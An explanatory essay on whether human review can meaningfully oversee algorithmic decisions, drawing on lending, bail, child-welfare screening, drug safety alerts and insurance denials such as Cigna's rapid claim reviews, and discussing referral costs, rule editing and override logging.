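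Financial officials have begun to doubt that people can usefully check individual outputs. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). In June, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, doubted that people could realistically check everything that AI agents do (*Agents of change*, 2026). Breeden was discussing agents that trade and make payments, not credit decisions. Members of an expert group that advises the Bank had raised a similar concern in February (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). However, a workshop of the same group listed a human in the loop among the features that can make AI more explainable,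 according to the Bank's June minutes.

The FSB consulted in June on sound practices for financial firms and published a final report in October. In the consultation, it describes oversight as meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It also suggests closer human oversight to compensate for AI that is hard to explain. These two ideas are in tension, because a reviewer who can't follow how a network reached its answer can't check its steps, and has to find errors by comparing the answer with other information about the case.

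### Where to put the reviewer

Some designs require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a bank where a loan officer reviews each recommendation, considers exceptional circumstances such as a recent job change, and then approves or overrides it. The officer can also pause the system if it shows systematic bias. At five minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 applications a day takes 83 hours, or about 11 full-time officers. If the bank employs only three, they will have to spend much less time on each case to keep up.

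Letting staff veto a decision afterwards takes fewer people than having them approve it in advance, because the system acts first and a monitor intervenes only if something looks wrong. This suits actions that can be undone. A lender can send an offer the next day to an applicant it wrongly refused, but it can't easily recall a loan, and a hospital can't take back a dose.

A bank or hospital can also set fixed limits that no policy may cross, such as a maximum dose or a ban on loans to anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 0.60. These limits are separate from the policy, so they work equally well with rules and networks. The lending limit would have stopped the evolved lending policy from approving an applicant with a ratio of 0.90 and no job. But the limit applies to everyone, so it will also block the occasional applicant who deserves a loan despite a high ratio.

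Referral sends only some cases to a person. For a case *x*, the bank should refer if

$$C_{\text{model}}(x) \;>\; C_{\text{reviewer}}(x) + c$$

where the first two terms are the expected costs of the model's error and the reviewer's error, and *c* is the cost of the review. As before, the bank loses $6,000 on a default and forgoes $1,000 by refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose a review costs $75, and the reviewer approves 40% of applicants who would default and refuses 20% of those who would repay.

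| Predicted chance of default | Model's decision | Expected cost of model's error | Expected cost of reviewer's error, plus review | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Approve | $180 | $341 | Model |
| 13% | Approve | $780 | $561 | Reviewer |
| 16% | Decline | $840 | $627 | Reviewer |
| 40% | Decline | $600 | $1,155 | Model |

On these figures, the bank should refer everyone with a predicted risk between about 7% and 23%. If the reviewer were no better than a coin toss, the cost would be $900 at a risk of 13% and $975 at 16%, and the bank should refer nobody. So the bank has to measure its reviewers' error rates on cases near the cut-off, because an officer who is usually right about easy applicants may be guessing about these.

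The calculation also assumes that the predicted risk is accurate. A network can give an applicant a 3% chance of default even when nobody like that applicant appears in its training data. With an evolved rule set, the bank gets a rough warning, because the program counts how many cases each rule applied to. The bank could then refer anyone whose decision depends on a rarely used rule. But the rules' coefficients aren't probabilities, so the bank can't put a total of 0.8 for declining and 0.6 for approving into the formula. It would need a separate predictor to use the formula.

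Referral can also harm the people it should protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a design that shows the lender the model's prediction, with a yellow flag when the model is uncertain. A lender who accepts an uncertain refusal passes any bias in the model on to the applicant. The paper finds it most troubling when the model leans towards approval but the lender refuses. If such refusals fall mainly on one group, its members are worse off than if the model had decided alone. A bank could prevent this by letting officers overturn only refusals, much as the health coverage rules concentrate on denials. However, *Unequal Uncertainty* finds little evidence that overturning refusals would correct bias against under-represented applicants.

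### Editing a rule

A reviewer who can read the rules can identify the condition that failed and propose a better one. Unlike an override, however, the edit may affect people the reviewer didn't consider.

Rule 1 adds 0.5 for declining if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above 0.40, rule 2 adds 0.3 for declining if there are at least two late payments, and rule 3 adds 0.6 for approving after at least four years in the job. The default is to approve. Applicant E has a high debt-to-income ratio, two late payments and five years in the job, so all three rules applied, and the bank refused the application by 0.8 to 0.6 when it added up the coefficients.

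Suppose an officer has noticed that people like E usually repay. Three edits would get them approved:

- **Edit 1** raises the threshold in rule 2 from two late payments to three.
- **Edit 2** restricts rule 2 to people with less than four years in the job.
- **Edit 3** adds a rule: IF the applicant has exactly 2 late payments AND at least 4 years in the job, THEN approve (0.3).

The table shows every group whose decision changes under at least one edit, with invented numbers from 10,000 past applications.

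| Group | People | Chance of default | Now | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ratio, 2 late payments, long in job (like E) | 60 | 12% | Decline | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| High ratio, 3 or more late payments, long in job | 40 | 35% | Decline | Decline | Approve | Decline |
| Low ratio, 2 late payments, short time in job | 200 | 22% | Decline | Approve | Decline | Decline |
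| Change in predicted profit | | | | −$98,400 | −$48,400 | +$9,600 |

Edit 1 does the most damage, although it looks the most natural. It approves 200 people who have little in common with E, because rule 2 was the only rule that stopped them from being approved by default. Edit 2 approves 40 people with worse payment records than E's. Edit 3 does what the officer wanted but lengthens the policy, and a bank that adds a rule for every exception will eventually have a policy too long for anyone to read.

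An edit can also change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision. Someone with a high ratio, two late payments and a short time in the job is refused both before and after edit 1. Before the edit, this applicant would have to fix both the debt and the late payments to get a loan. Afterwards, the late payments no longer count, so a refusal letter that still listed them would be wrong.

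Before adopting an edit, the bank should therefore run the old and new policies on all its past applications and list every decision and every reason that changes, broken down by protected group. Past applications won't include every kind of applicant, but if the rule set is short, a solver like the ones that find sufficient reasons can search for any possible applicant whom the two policies treat differently. Estimating the profit is harder. The bank refused everyone in the table, so it doesn't know whether they would have repaid and has to use a predictor to estimate their chances of default.

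Shahrzad and colleagues write in their abstract that it "may also be possible" to edit evolved rules to remove biases. Later in the paper they say more firmly that this can be done, but they leave the editing facility for future work and don't test any edits. Deleting the condition about Asian patients from their insulin rule would take seconds, but most adults who match that rule also match the rules for glyburide and tolazamide, and the drug with the highest coefficient is chosen. If that drug is insulin, the deletion moves every Asian patient who meets the other conditions onto insulin. Otherwise, those patients may all keep their current drug. The printed rules omit the coefficients, so a doctor can't tell which would happen. The deletion would also leave in place the condition that treats Hispanic patients differently.

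A bank that uses a neural network can override single cases, set limits outside the network, and place an exception like edit 3 in front of it. To change the network's own policy, the bank has to retrain it, for example on corrected data or with a new penalty. Retraining can shift all the weights, so it may change decisions that nobody meant to change. The bank can compare the old and new networks on past applications, but proving that they agree on all other possible applicants is usually impractical for a large network. Short rule sets are easier to check in this way, though this helps only if somebody runs the checks.

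### When people overrule a score

Two randomised experiments in lending had different results. In one, *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) gave some of the lenders using an AI-based credit model a slider for adjusting its output. They found that this discretion improved lending decisions on average. The slider let lenders add what they knew about a customer without discarding the model's estimate.

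*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters with an algorithm on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Its advantage was greater for riskier and more complex loans, the ones a bank would be most inclined to refer to a person. The experiment didn't test people who could overrule an algorithm, so it doesn't contradict Costello and colleagues, but it suggests that a bank shouldn't assume people handle difficult applications better.

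Judges deciding on bail can also follow or overrule a risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that a model that also had the information available to judges predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges were apparently picking out the relevant parts of that information. The sample had only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people.

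*Unequal Uncertainty* similarly describes most of lenders' overrides as either no better than random or favourable to groups that already have an advantage. This is compatible with the improvement Costello and colleagues found, since a few well-informed lenders can raise the average. A bank should therefore find out which of its officers make good overrides before giving them all the same discretion.

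In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare screeners use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and showed wrong scores, which made it possible to test whether staff notice such errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Screeners had begun to follow the tool after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

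The screeners didn't need to understand the model to do this. They could see that a score didn't fit because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. In a later study of the same tool, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. In contrast, *Man and machine* cites research on sentencing in which judges' departures from the recommendation may have reflected bias against Black defendants.

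### Readable rules that people ignore

Hospitals have decades of experience with readable rules that staff can override. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against rules such as "IF the patient takes warfarin AND the doctor orders ibuprofen, THEN warn about bleeding". The doctor can fully understand the warning and dismiss it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts.

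Many overrides of drug alerts are sensible, as when the patient has already taken both interacting drugs for years without trouble. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 outpatient drug alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%. Reviewers judged a sample of the overrides and considered about half appropriate, but the share varied greatly by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
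|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% | About 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | About 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often. The allergy overrides were mostly due to poor rules, which flagged many harmless cases, while the kidney overrides were mostly mistakes by clinicians. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference and might switch off the kidney alerts, which doctors needed to heed.

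Doctors who see many useless warnings tend to stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Making each rule easier to read wouldn't help much. A hospital would have to remove the rules that seldom matter, and it can identify them only by checking which overrides were appropriate.

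### Signing off insurance denials

Staff can also agree with a system too readily. In 2023, ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared the code for each procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

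The Cigna system shows that a readable policy does not guarantee a careful review. Its list of procedures and accepted diagnoses was about as transparent as a policy can be, and the doctors who reviewed claims had full authority to approve them. But they could not read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so any fact missing from the codes had no influence on the decision.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued in 2023, alleging that the insurer used the estimates to stop paying for Medicare Advantage patients' care against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth replied that the program only helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions, which the company bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within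 1% of the program's estimate. If so, the staff had the authority to depart from the estimates but a strong incentive not to.

The plaintiffs allege that the program is wrong more than 90% of the time, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals are troubling, but they don't show the error rate for the other 99,800 denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

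Cases like these support Ben Green's critique in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto staff who had little control over it. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their planned oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal. An insurer's 1.2-second reviews would be unlikely to meet that standard. The Allegheny study is evidence that oversight can work, but it came from one workplace with well-informed screeners.

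### What to record about each override

The FSB's consultation advises firms to track overrides, look for patterns and use them to improve both the system and the oversight. For AI agents, it suggests investigating staff who approve everything as well as those who constantly overrule the system. A simple count of overrides isn't enough for much of this, as the drug alerts showed. Learning from the wrong records can also make a policy more biased.

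Suppose a lending policy refuses 1,000 applicants with similar predicted risks near the cut-off, 500 from group X and 500 from group Y. Officers overrule it and approve 100 from X and 40 from Y. Of these borrowers, 12 from X and 2 from Y default. If the bank retrains its policy to imitate the officers, the policy will learn to prefer group X. But the loans to X earn an average of $160 each and the loans to Y earn $650, which suggests that the officers demanded more of applicants from Y. The difference doesn't prove this, because there were few defaults and the next applicants from Y might have been much riskier than the 40 who got loans.

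To find this pattern, the bank has to record each loan's outcome along with the override. It also needs to record the facts as the officer saw them, the version of the policy in use, the rules or score behind its recommendation, and the officer's identity, reason and time spent. If an officer relied on a fact that the policy lacks, such as a signed contract for a better job, the log should include that fact and the evidence for it. When the same fact appears in many successful overrides, the bank can start collecting it from all applicants. Neither a rule nor a network can use it reliably before then. The log must also include cases where the officer agreed with the system, so that the bank can compare them with the overrides.

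Even a full log lacks outcomes for the 860 applicants whose refusals stood. The bank can fill part of this gap by approving a small random sample of them. Near the cut-off, at a 16% chance of default, each loan loses $120 on average, so 50 loans would cost only about $6,000.

A bank can test for rubber-stamping in a similar way. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions that tested whether showing reviewers a different score for the same person changes their decision. A bank with two equally accurate models could choose at random which model's score an officer sees. When the models disagree about an applicant, an officer who weighs the whole file should often reach the same decision with either score. If officers' decisions follow whichever score they see, their reviews add nothing to the model.
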